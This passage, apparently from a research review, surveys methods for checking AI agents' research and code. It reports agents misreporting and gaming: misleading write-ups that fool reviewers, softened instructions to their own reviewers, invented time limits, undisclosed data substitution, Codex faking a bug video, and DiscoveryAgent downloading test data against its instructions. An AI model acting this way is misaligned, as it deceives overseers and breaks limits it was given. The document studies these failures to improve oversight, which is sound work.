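One way to compensate for low recall is to review the work several times. If each review independently finds a share r of the errors, n reviews together find 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ of them. At 27% recall, three reviews would find 1 − 0.73³, or 61%.

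This assumes that a review is as likely to find an error that an earlier review missed as it is to find any other error. In Song's experiment, the fresh reviews found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors about how the work would behave in its intended environment. If half of the errors were impossible for the model to find and it found each of the others 54% of the time, one review would still find 27% of all the errors, but extra reviews would soon stop helping.

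| Number of reviews | Every error equally easy to find | Half the errors invisible to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 61% | 45% |
| 10 | 96% | 50% |

Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, which is between the values in the two columns. The second review found about 21% of the errors the first had missed, compared with the 27% expected if the reviews were independent.

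A different model might miss different errors. In Song's later study, one fresh review by Claude plus one by another company's model found 56.7% of the errors. This was not significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, found, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, scored no higher than Claude did on its own work. Different models' errors may also become more alike as the models improve. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones made more similar errors.

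Repeated reviews also produce more false findings. A fresh review in the first experiment returned 4.5 findings on average, and 3.1 of them matched no planted error. Three reviews could therefore produce up to nine unmatched findings for each piece of work while finding about three of its five planted errors.

The 27% recall is specific to that experiment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The agents could search the whole project, and only their five most important comments counted. Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewer in Song's first experiment, caught 47.7% of these bugs, and Claude Opus 5, released a few months later, caught 71.9%. Performance was much lower on private company code, where agents more often needed to know the wider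 project to recognise a bug.

Making one reviewer more thorough may be worth more than adding reviewers. Prompts that encouraged a reviewer to explore the code further improved detection by 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%, while a group of agents improved it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. But Yang and colleagues measured only whether the agents found the known bug, so an agent that made four useless comments and one correct one would get full credit.

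### The cost of false alarms

A reviewer that rejects everything finds every error, so recall means little without the rate of false alarms. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models judged from the text alone whether each program met its requirement. With one prompt they gave only a verdict, and with another they also had to explain any rejection and propose a fix.

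The longer prompt made most of the models reject more correct programs. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 73.2% when it also had to explain its verdict and fix the program. In almost half of the explanations for these rejections, GPT-4o claimed that the program's logic was flawed, often without giving an input that would make it fail. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that was not in the task.

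In November 2026, Farrag's *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. It also found a silent error in the original study's materials. The test code for MBPP, another set of Python tasks, defined its checks inside a function that was never called, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag called the checks, all the faulty programs failed, as did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries.

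Farrag then searched for inputs that would break the programs the reviewers had rejected. In all, 79 programs that an earlier audit had judged correct were defective, so many apparent false alarms were real findings. The table shows how the share of correct programs that reviewers rejected changed with the models and the quality of the labels.

| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
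|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels audited with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, disputed labels checked individually | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The audited figures also include Java versions of some tasks, so not all of the decline comes from better labels. The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. Still, newer models appear to raise far fewer false alarms than the original study suggested, and they accepted about 1% of the faulty programs.

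The share of alarms that are false depends on how much of the code is faulty. Suppose a reviewer explains and fixes 100 programs, ten of them faulty. At the rates in the last row, it flags 9.9 faulty programs and 5.3 correct ones, so about a third of its alarms are false. If only one program in 100 is faulty, it raises nearly six false alarms for each real one.

A false alarm does more damage if an agent acts on it. Of 121 fixes that the models proposed for programs still considered correct, 35 failed the tests or did not run. Of the fixes for faulty programs, 93.1% passed. An agent that follows every review without checking it will repair many faults and create some new ones. Permission to run code doesn't remove this risk by itself, since a Codex agent in Farrag's study mostly ran its own rewritten version instead of the program under review.

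Some developers filter the findings instead. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a tool at GA technologies that starts its reviewers without the earlier conversation. A reviewer may report a problem only if it could cause a fault in live software or extra work later, it would affect others who write similar code, and the reviewer has grounds that would persuade the developer. This rule may suit a large shared codebase, but it could easily exclude the extractor fault, because that fault affects one script that nobody else will use.

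### When the write-up misleads the reviewer

A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't see the old conversation, but the finished work often includes the agent's own account of what it did. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how such accounts affected reviews by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The essay draws mostly on its author's use of these models for long and difficult tasks.

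Separate reviewers helped. When the author told them not to trust existing descriptions, they gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. On harder tasks, a write-up sometimes convinced a reviewer that the agent had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers missed cheating much more often without such instructions. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review milder.

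In one case, the author had agents build a set of questions that each took several steps to answer. The first version gave away an intermediate answer in the question. When the author asked to see some of the data, the model showed a neat sample without comment. When the author asked whether there were any issues, it identified the problem immediately. The model could evidently recognise the fault, but whether it reported the fault depended on how the request was worded.

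Misleading write-ups also make it risky to let a reviewer choose the best of several runs. According to Redwood Research, runs that cheated and overstated their results achieved less but looked better, so reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to progress. Even when a review was accurate, some agents did not fix the fault. They cited nonexistent time limits or listed the fault as a limitation, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations that added caveats instead of running better experiments.

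These are one person's observations, without counts, from tasks near the limit of what the models could do. They may overstate how often reviewers are misled in routine work. Yang and colleagues provide some independent support, since they also found agents that trusted misleading change descriptions or code comments.

### Known errors in economics papers

Published research can be used to test reviewers on errors that people made by accident. City Journal reports that a charity hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend a 2021 study by Moretti, which found that inventors in larger technology clusters produce more patents. The study had passed peer review at the *American Economic Review*, but Wiebe describes ten problems with it in *Moretti replication published in AER*. The journal has accepted a comment on these problems.

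In *Can AI do replications?*, Wiebe then tested whether models could find the same problems. For each problem, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 received the paper and the relevant code, and Wiebe graded their answers out of ten. Refine, a paid service for reviewing papers, received the paper and code as a single document. GPT-5.2 averaged 5.8, GPT-5.4 averaged 5.9 and Refine averaged 2.3. Refine scored lower partly because users can't direct it to a particular result and it isn't designed to check code.

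All three found one of the most damaging errors. The study needed changes over time within each city to rule out other explanations for the link between clusters and patents. The original code ran without any sign of trouble, but it calculated these changes without first sorting the data by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's. When Wiebe corrected this, the effect disappeared.

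The two GPT models often found different problems. GPT-5.2 noticed that the code added 0.00001 to each citation count before taking its logarithm, which gives enormous weight to the difference between zero citations and one. With a more common method, the estimated effect of cluster size on patent quality changes from positive to negative. GPT-5.4 missed this but found that another analysis had left out necessary terms. GPT-5.2 missed that omission, though it had found it before. Taking the better of their two grades on each problem gives an average of 7.2.

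Neither model noticed that an adjustment for the number of co-authors cancelled itself out in the citation analysis. To see this, a reviewer has to look up how a different file defines the variables. Wiebe's test was easier than an ordinary review in one respect, because someone who already knew the errors had selected the code. The test included no correct results for comparison, so it can't measure how often the models raise false alarms.

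*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) tested models on mathematical errors that Toda had helped to identify or correct in four published papers. The hardest case was a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, which contained an error that had gone unnoticed for about 40 years. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 first rated the flawed proof correct, Refine raised only minor issues, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro rated the result correct but the proof not fully rigorous. When Toda asked why one step followed, ChatGPT identified the step as invalid. After several more prompts, it constructed a valid counterexample.

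ChatGPT needed less help with a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. Asked once to check a named proof, it found the error, gave a counterexample and gave a correct proof of the original statement. A correction was published in 2023, so the model may have seen it in training. In the Tirole case, the model had no web access and its counterexample differed from the published one, but it needed a person to point to the faulty step. All four papers contained errors, so the test can't show whether the same questioning would have led the models to reject a correct proof.

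## Do checks that run the code find what reading misses?

A reviewer can read an agent's report, read the run record behind it, or run something, such as the original script or a new calculation on the saved data. Only the last counts as an executed check. Part of the benefit of executed checks may come just from seeing the run record, where Song found the problem with the third run of self-reviews.

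### The paper alone, and the paper with its logs and code

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for hidden faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take research from an idea to a finished paper. They checked whether the systems leaked test data into training or chose easy datasets. They also checked for metric misuse, which means reporting the measure that makes a result look best when another fits the question better, and for post-hoc selection, which means running many versions, looking at their test scores and reporting only the winner.

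Post-hoc selection inflates a score even if every run is correct. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on a different set of 400 questions. The best will score about 74% on average, through luck alone.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems used test scores to choose among experiments. They had each system choose one of five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst results during development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. Both systems did better when choosing metrics. Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse, though Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed the metrics.

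To test for leakage, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a model that had learned the true rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a sample or with data it had generated, rather than training on the test data, and its papers did not always disclose this.

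Luo and colleagues then measured how well an automated auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. The table gives the share of faulty projects it flagged and the share of sound projects it flagged by mistake.

| Fault | Paper alone: found | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: found | With logs and code: false alarms |
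|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The model was right 51.4% of the time with only the paper, about the same as random guessing, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. It ran nothing in either case, so the whole gain came from having more to read.

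The leakage result probably overstates that gain. Luo and colleagues planted the leaks by changing the code and then altering the logs to match. They apparently left the papers unchanged, so an auditor with only the paper had little to find. An accidental leak might leave fewer signs in the logs. False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use. If ten projects in 100 contained a fault, the auditor would flag about eight of them, along with 27 of the 90 sound ones.

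A current model would probably do better with the same files. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automated verifiers on economics papers that each contained one error. The best verifiers found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and 99% in July 2026, though recall fell when a paper contained several.

### Does the report match the record?

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a research system that saves the full state of its work after every step, so that separate audit agents can search it later. To test these agents, the researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and corrupted 25 of them, for instance by raising a score, deleting a caveat, or describing a validation that never took place. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

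An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 of 0.965 with access to the records, but only 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging every claim would have scored higher, at 0.667, because half the claims were corrupt. However, the auditor could also label a claim "uncertain", which counted as a miss, so its score may have been low partly because it sensibly declined to judge without evidence.

How a system organises its record also affects how well auditors can check it. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other research systems, and the auditors did less well. In one case, the report gave an error rate of 34% instead of the true 43%, and only five of nine auditors noticed, because the true figure was hard to find in a notebook's output. In another, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The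 evidence was scattered across several experiments.

These auditors could read the files but not rerun the research, and all the corruptions were in the report. The test therefore measures whether an auditor can tell when a report does not match its record. Comparing the two would not expose the faulty extractor in the comparison of prompts A and B.

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They planted 36 errors, leaving out the most obvious ones, in a paper that described one of the system's runs. They then randomly divided eight machine-learning researchers into two groups of four. Both groups had the paper and the code, and one hour to work. One group also had the saved records and an audit agent.

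| Average per person | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people. Even if everyone in one group had outscored everyone in the other, dividing the eight people at random would produce that result one time in 35. The group without the audit agent also could not use any AI tools, so perhaps any capable model with access to the code would have helped as much. The researchers with an audit agent still found only about a tenth of the planted errors each.

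The audit agents also helped diagnose a fault that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data, against its instructions, while predicting the effects of protein mutations. An audit agent traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. Queen and colleagues then restored the system to its state before that round and continued with tighter restrictions.

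### What 936 agents found in each other's work

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, goes further because some of its reviewers ran code. Maier describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories, with about two-thirds of the agents running on Claude models, worked for twelve weeks. They wrote 936 studies, mostly about small open language models, and saved the code and data for each. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

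In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal whose referees were agents that saw only the text of each submission. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If all the corrected versions count as sound, the referees were right about 17 of 32 drafts, again close to chance. This count is a little unfair to the referees, because the corrected versions disclosed the limitation and may not have removed it. The agent that edited the journal concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

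When the journal ran out of credit for its referees, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. In one study, the program that checked answers simply looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt already contained the functions that the model had to find. The third study's code replaced the model's failed attempts with the right answer. All three faults can be found by reading the code, without running it.

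A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the saved data. The study's headline conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones, so the referees often misjudged how much a criticism mattered. The scripts could contain errors, and several criticisms may have concerned the same study, so the 77 major criticisms don't necessarily refute 77 different studies.

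Other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This does not contradict the guest editor's results, because a recalculation only shows that the reported number follows from the saved output. The guest editor's scripts applied a much harder test by checking whether the conclusion held up against a specific objection.

In one episode, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A service returns a rate-limit error when it refuses a request because the user has sent too many, so the plot showed the limits of the service, not of the models. Recalculating the plot from the saved output would have reproduced the same collapse, but counting the failed requests would have exposed the mistake.

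### Misread nulls and missing novelty

The agents had more trouble interpreting their numbers than calculating them. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result (no significant effect), 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed. In the comparison of prompts A and B, a working extractor and 400 questions per prompt would typically give B a lead of about 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +8. An agent that reports "the prompts are equally good" has ignored the possibility that B is 8 points better. Rerunning the significance test would only confirm that the result is not significant. A script that calculates the interval would reveal the problem, but someone has to think to request that calculation.

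Careful checking did not make the studies more original either. Ahmad and colleagues had two Gemini models compare 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored about 2 points higher out of 10 for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports this as showing that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. But according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured replication process, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The two judges also read only text, and all 21 text-only judge set-ups in the study failed a simple check with scrambled text.

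The gap in novelty was much wider in continual learning, where a model must learn new things without losing old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. Part of this gap comes from selection, because leading conferences had accepted all the human papers, while the agent studies had not been screened this way.

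### Reading and computing from the same evidence

In most of these comparisons, the better check also had more material to work with. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) instead gave a program and two language-model judges the same evidence. Their tool, ARATest, turns a written claim into a test that fixes which numbers to compare, on which cases, and by what rule. For instance, one published claim is that, on four named datasets, a new measure predicts a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data better than the usual measure does. The test compares the two measures on only those four datasets. The new measure does far worse on a fifth dataset, but the test still passes because the claim explicitly excludes that dataset.

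He et al. planted 553 faults in tables of results. ARATest found all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 correct cases. A model that judged the evidence directly found 342, and a model with a calculator found 319, so arithmetic was apparently not the main difficulty. Both models also took nine to ten times longer per check than ARATest.

The perfect score is not very surprising, because once a claim has been turned into an exact comparison, a program will catch any fault that breaks it. Turning claims into such comparisons is harder. Of 243 claims in 33 existing research records, He and colleagues could turn only 54 into tests with evidence attached, and only 40 of those gave a verdict. Eight claims failed. Two of the failures exposed errors in published papers, where a sentence contradicted the paper's own table, and the papers' authors confirmed both errors. Four came from faults in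 the compiled records rather than in the papers, so a failed test does not always mean that a paper is wrong.

Executed checks can also give people evidence they can verify quickly. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 machine-learning papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies and wrote executable checks for about half of them. Eleven researchers examined 120 findings and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10.0% if trivial findings count as well. The agent had already discarded doubtful findings in a separate pass, so the low error rate may not be due to the checks alone. The researchers judged what the agent reported, so the error rate doesn't show how many discrepancies it missed.

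### What an executed check can expose

Many experiments cannot be rerun in full. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) notes that a full run may cost more than a conference can afford, and that privacy rules may prevent the data from being shared. Some authors supply only a short demonstration. In just 8% of the papers, Iversen and colleagues' agent located the code behind every result it traced.

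Code can rerun successfully and still contain errors. Of the 110 articles in Brodeur's project, 26 had substantive coding errors, according to Torres's *No. 034* (2026). Only 16 or 17 of the articles failed to reproduce, so even if all of those had coding errors, at least nine articles with errors reproduced successfully.

The extractor fault shows why. The table lists several ways to check B's score, starting with those that depend on the extractor's output.

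| Check | What it returns for B | Does it expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with the saved scores | 57.6% in both | No |
| Recalculate the accuracy from the saved scores | 57.6% | No |
| Run the original scoring script again on the saved replies | 57.6% | No |
| Score the saved replies with a newly written extractor | About 72% | Yes, unless the new extractor has the same fault |
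| Read ten of the replies marked wrong | Three or four correct answers | Almost certainly |

About a third of the replies marked wrong are correct, so reading ten of them has about a 98% chance of turning up at least one correct reply. This check runs no code, yet it does better than three checks that recompute or compare numbers. A check that runs code can expose a fault only if it doesn't depend on the faulty part. Even a new extractor may repeat the fault, because the same model may make the same assumption twice. Maier reports that the 936 agents shared blind spots because so many ran on the same families of models.

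Checks that run code are most useful when they change something and measure the effect. One agent found leaked benchmark answers in its own submission. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, the result was no longer significant, and the agent withdrew the paper. Some of DiscoveryAgent's audit agents could run new analyses, and they re-examined a finding that certain immune-system genes are unusually good drug targets. The finding held up in an independent set of genes, but once the agents allowed for how thoroughly researchers had studied each gene, only the link with one type of drug remained.

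An invalid measure is harder to expose by running code. In the same project, DiscoveryAgent needed to group paralogs, genes that arose as copies of one another. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as one family. Rerunning the code, or writing a new program to the same definition, would have produced the same families. A later audit found the mistake, but recognising it required a reviewer who knows what a paralog is. The agent in the shadow evaluations that measured personality by counting words had a similar problem, because a recount would not have made word counts a better measure.

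## Which checks can be built into an experiment before it runs?

A plan can require checks that make the run produce the evidence an auditor would otherwise have to search for. These checks help only if they test the part that is wrong. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 a database of 12,499 porous crystals and up to a week to find the one that stores the most methane. Eight sessions, chosen at random, had to pass seven checks, including a fresh rerun of their main result. The other eight received the same scientific advice without enforcement.

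All eight checked agents reran their main calculation from saved files, as did one of the eight unchecked agents. But 15 of the 16 named the same faulty database entry as the best crystal. Some of the crystal's charged ions had been lost when the database was prepared, and the simulation treated the space they left as room for methane. Rerunning the calculation gives the same wrong result. The sixteenth agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined the entry. Because nearly every agent made the same error, the trial could hardly have detected better conclusions in one group. Still, none of the seven checks exposed the missing ions.

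The eight checks below target different faults. No study has tested them as a set, and the effects of some have not been measured, so this section uses the comparison of prompts A and B as a worked example.

### A predicted range and a completion list

People tend to look for silent errors when a result surprises them, as the programmers in *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (2026) did. An agent can write the result it expects into the plan in a few lines. For example, it might predict that switching from prompt A's wording to prompt B's will change accuracy by at most 5 points either way. With 400 questions per prompt, noise of two standard errors would add about 6.4 points, so the agent should stop the analysis if the gap is above 11.4 points.

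The faulty extractor produces a gap of 12.4 points, just outside the range. If it misread 15% of B's replies instead of 20%, the gap would be 8.8 points and the check would miss the fault. The plan also has to include what to do when a result falls outside the range, because agents can explain away a surprising result. At least ten of the agents in Kim's trial noted something odd about the faulty crystal, such as its low density, and took it as the reason for the high score. In the extractor example, the next step should be to read B's raw replies.

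*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four attempts at autonomous research with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, describes a more obvious case. The system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline had performed 95% below published results. Comparing the baseline with an expected range written down before the run would have caught this.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) made the closest measurement of such a rule in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, using programs that Codex had written with GPT-6.1 Sol to play games and manage online services. They changed the programs' environment and counted the failures that different alarms missed. In three settings, a simple alarm that went off when successes fell below half their usual number missed 7% to 9% of failures, while Codex's own checks missed 52% to 64%. The comparison favors the simple alarm because the study also defined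 a failure as losing more than half the usual score.

The completion list contains every result the plan requires. In the example it has 800 rows, one for each question under each prompt, and a script ticks off a row only when it finds a saved and scored reply. The list must come from the plan because the launcher (the script that starts the runs) may itself be faulty. If it drops 40 of B's questions, a list made by the launcher will show B as complete, with 360 out of 360 replies. A list from the plan would also have revealed the missing comparison in the AI Village survey. It cannot reveal the extractor fault, because all 800 replies exist.

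The list should name methods as well as files. In one attempt described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, training kept timing out, and the agent gradually replaced the planned search method with a much simpler one. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) requires the plan to list its outputs, the commands that verify them and the conditions for completion. A separate validator then checks each step using the files and the run rather than the agent's summary. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a register that links each planned rule to the verdict a run produced. Neither of the last two papers measures how many omissions its method catches.

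### Testing the measuring parts on known answers

A known-answer test runs each measuring component on inputs whose correct output is already known. For the extractor, these are replies such as "that leaves 18 apples", each paired with the number the extractor should return. Taking about 20 replies per prompt from a short pilot is better than inventing them, because invented replies will contain only the endings the programmer has thought of. If the pilot replies included one of B's unusual endings, the test would expose the fault. This would require 40 model calls and a few minutes of reading.

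The test misses formats that don't appear in the pilot. It also can't show that the component measures the right thing, as with the word counts that were used to measure personality.

Agents seem to skip this test unless forced to run it. None of the 16 agents in Kim's trial tried its tools on chemistry with a known answer. One agent wrote a charge check and correctly found a charge of +8 on the faulty crystal's copper centres, but then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file. Kim's own charge check, which the agents never saw, correctly returned zero for 70 neutral structures before it flagged 406 database entries, including the faulty one.

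*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about cause and effect from existing data. To check the whole analysis, the system first generates artificial datasets in which the effect has a known size or is absent. If the analysis code doesn't recover the correct answer, the system sends the code back for repair, for up to 12 rounds.

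On 33 benchmark cases, each with a precise and a vague version of the question, the system's estimates were not consistently more accurate than those from a single script by Claude Opus 4.6, and the system more often failed to give a confidence interval. One of the single script's intervals pointed in the wrong direction and none of the system's did, but one case is too few to establish a difference. Some of the system's scripts never passed the test in their 12 rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of passing it.

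Experiments that train a model have more parts to test. The loss, which measures the model's error during training, can keep falling even when the model is learning from the wrong data. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at Amazon that compares each part with a reference that the code under test did not produce. For example, it fills every parameter with a "not a number" marker before loading a saved model, so any parameter the loader skips still holds the marker afterward.

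In September and October 2026, this system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. Nobody knows how many it missed. Other tools take related approaches:

- *TTrace* (2025) compares the intermediate values of a training run with those of a trusted program.
- TrainCheck, which *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes, infers rules that normal training obeys and watches for violations.
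- *torchtest2* (2026) packs sanity checks for a model into a single call.

These tools are for training code, so the extractor still needs its own test.

### Negative and positive controls

A negative control is a test in which the effect should be absent, such as the gene search with shuffled outcomes, so any effect that appears points to a fault. The obvious negative controls for the prompt comparison would miss the extractor fault. Running prompt A against itself gives no gap because the extractor reads A's replies correctly, and shuffling the labels A and B across the saved scores also removes the gap.

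A control can expose this fault only if it keeps the difference in phrasing and removes any difference in correctness. The agent could take 100 correct answers and write each one twice, once in the style of A's replies and once in the style of B's. The true gap in accuracy is then zero, but the faulty extractor gives 100% and 80%. This check is very easy to run, though someone has to suspect that phrasing matters.

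According to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a negative control must pass through the whole analysis, including any step that selects the best result. Otherwise it underestimates how often the procedure finds an effect in noise. *CONFIRM* (2026) uses data with random labels to test five automatic checks on brain-imaging claims, and sets the checks' thresholds before the analysis runs.

A positive control contains an effect that the experiment should detect. The agent could simulate the prompt comparison many times with a true 2-point lead for B, which would show that 400 questions per prompt are too few to detect that lead reliably. The simulation takes seconds, but it uses made-up scores, so it doesn't test the extractor.

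Checks need positive controls too. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system in which 67 checks had been running empty code for months without raising an alarm. Wu's remedy is to break the system on purpose and see whether each check raises an alarm. When a check's tolerance might be wide enough to hide a fault, Wen and colleagues plant that fault in a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it catches the fault.

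### Counting failures and missing data

Every run should report, for each condition, how many calls failed, how many replies the extractor could not parse and how many cases the analysis dropped. These counts take little effort to collect. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), an extractor parsed only 44% of a Qwen model's answers and scored the other 56% as wrong. The proposed remedy is to require such an extractor to parse at least 95% of replies.

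*CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models handle compressed text, applies the same threshold to its uncompressed baseline. Of 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition, 45 fell below the threshold. Some models seemed to improve with compression partly because the extractor could read more of their replies.

If the extractor in the prompt comparison returns nothing for the replies it can't handle, B's parse rate is 80% and this check stops the analysis. But a 95% threshold is too loose here, because B would pass with 4% of its replies unparsed. If all of A's replies were parsed, B would then lose 2.9 points, more than its true lead. The plan should therefore also limit the difference between the two parse rates. If the extractor returns a wrong number instead of nothing, the reply still counts as parsed, so the parse rate looks perfect despite the error.

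Minimum counts can catch runs that did almost no work. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a model that rejected one of the harness's settings. Every task failed after one call, but the harness hid the error and the run still left a plausible log. The paper recommends requiring a minimum number of model calls per task. The system in *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) fails any run in which an agent retrieves data three or more times but computes no statistics. It also bans made-up substitute data, so a tool that can't reach its source must report a failure.

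A suspicious row count may not lead an agent to fix its query. In *SilentProbe* (2026), 94 of 192 agent runs ended with a database query that returned no rows. The agents retried with a different value in 11 of these runs, but none of the retries returned a result.

### How many replies to read by hand

After the run, someone traces a few cases from the raw reply through the extracted number to the final score. If the extractor misreads a share q of the replies, a random sample of n replies has a 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ chance of including at least one misreading. The table holds only if the person checking recognises every misreading.

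| Share of replies misread | Chance of finding one in 20 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | 14 |
| 10% | 87.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 64.2% | 59 |
| 2% | 33.2% | 149 |

Checking twenty of B's replies is therefore almost certain to expose the fault in the example. Checking twenty drawn from both prompts together would have an 88% chance, because only a tenth of all the replies are misread, so each condition needs its own sample.

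A 2% fault would usually go unnoticed. It would cut B's score by 1.4 points and its lead from 2.0 points to 0.6, which matters if the experiment is large enough to measure a lead that small. Reading 20 replies that the script marked wrong raises the chance of finding the fault to about 63%, but that sample would miss any wrong answers that the script marked right.

A model can do some of the reading. For *LogicSkills* (2026), GPT-4o compared 100 randomly chosen extractions with the original replies and flagged five. A person reviewed those five and ten others, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. This saves human effort, but only GPT-4o checked the other 85 extractions.

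The harness should choose the replies to inspect, since an agent that chooses its own examples may present only the neat ones. The check should also use the replies themselves, not a demonstration the agent has prepared. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named a change and said that a test had confirmed it. When Luu asked for a video, Codex produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu then tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had set up an artificial browser environment to fake the bug in the video.

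Luu still asks agents for such evidence. In Luu's experience, requiring a video or similar artifact slightly reduces the number of false bug reports, and checking the artifact independently reduces it further. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* recommends verifying every stage against raw data and logs instead of a model's interpretation of them. It also recommends writing a log of decisions at the end of each session, because its agents forgot earlier settings. These are practitioners' impressions, without published error rates.

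### Writing the measuring code a second time

In a separate reimplementation, a second agent writes the extractor from the plan without seeing the first version. A script then compares the two versions' outputs on every saved reply. If the second version is correct, the two disagree on about 80 of B's replies and none of A's. Comparing only total scores is a weaker check, because two faulty programs can produce similar totals.

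A second version of the code may repeat the first one's mistake. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write the same missile-interception program using 23 models and three programming languages. They then ran the 48 versions that passed an initial test on a million further cases. At least two versions failed on 429 of those cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

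Taking the majority answer of three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. In an experiment, disagreements between the versions are probably more useful than the majority answer, because they show which replies to read.

An agent can write a second extractor in a few minutes, but writing a second version of a whole training program could double the work in a project. A second version also doesn't protect against a fault in data that both versions use. Kim's 16 agents searched the database in different ways and still chose the same faulty crystal.

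### Blocking the report

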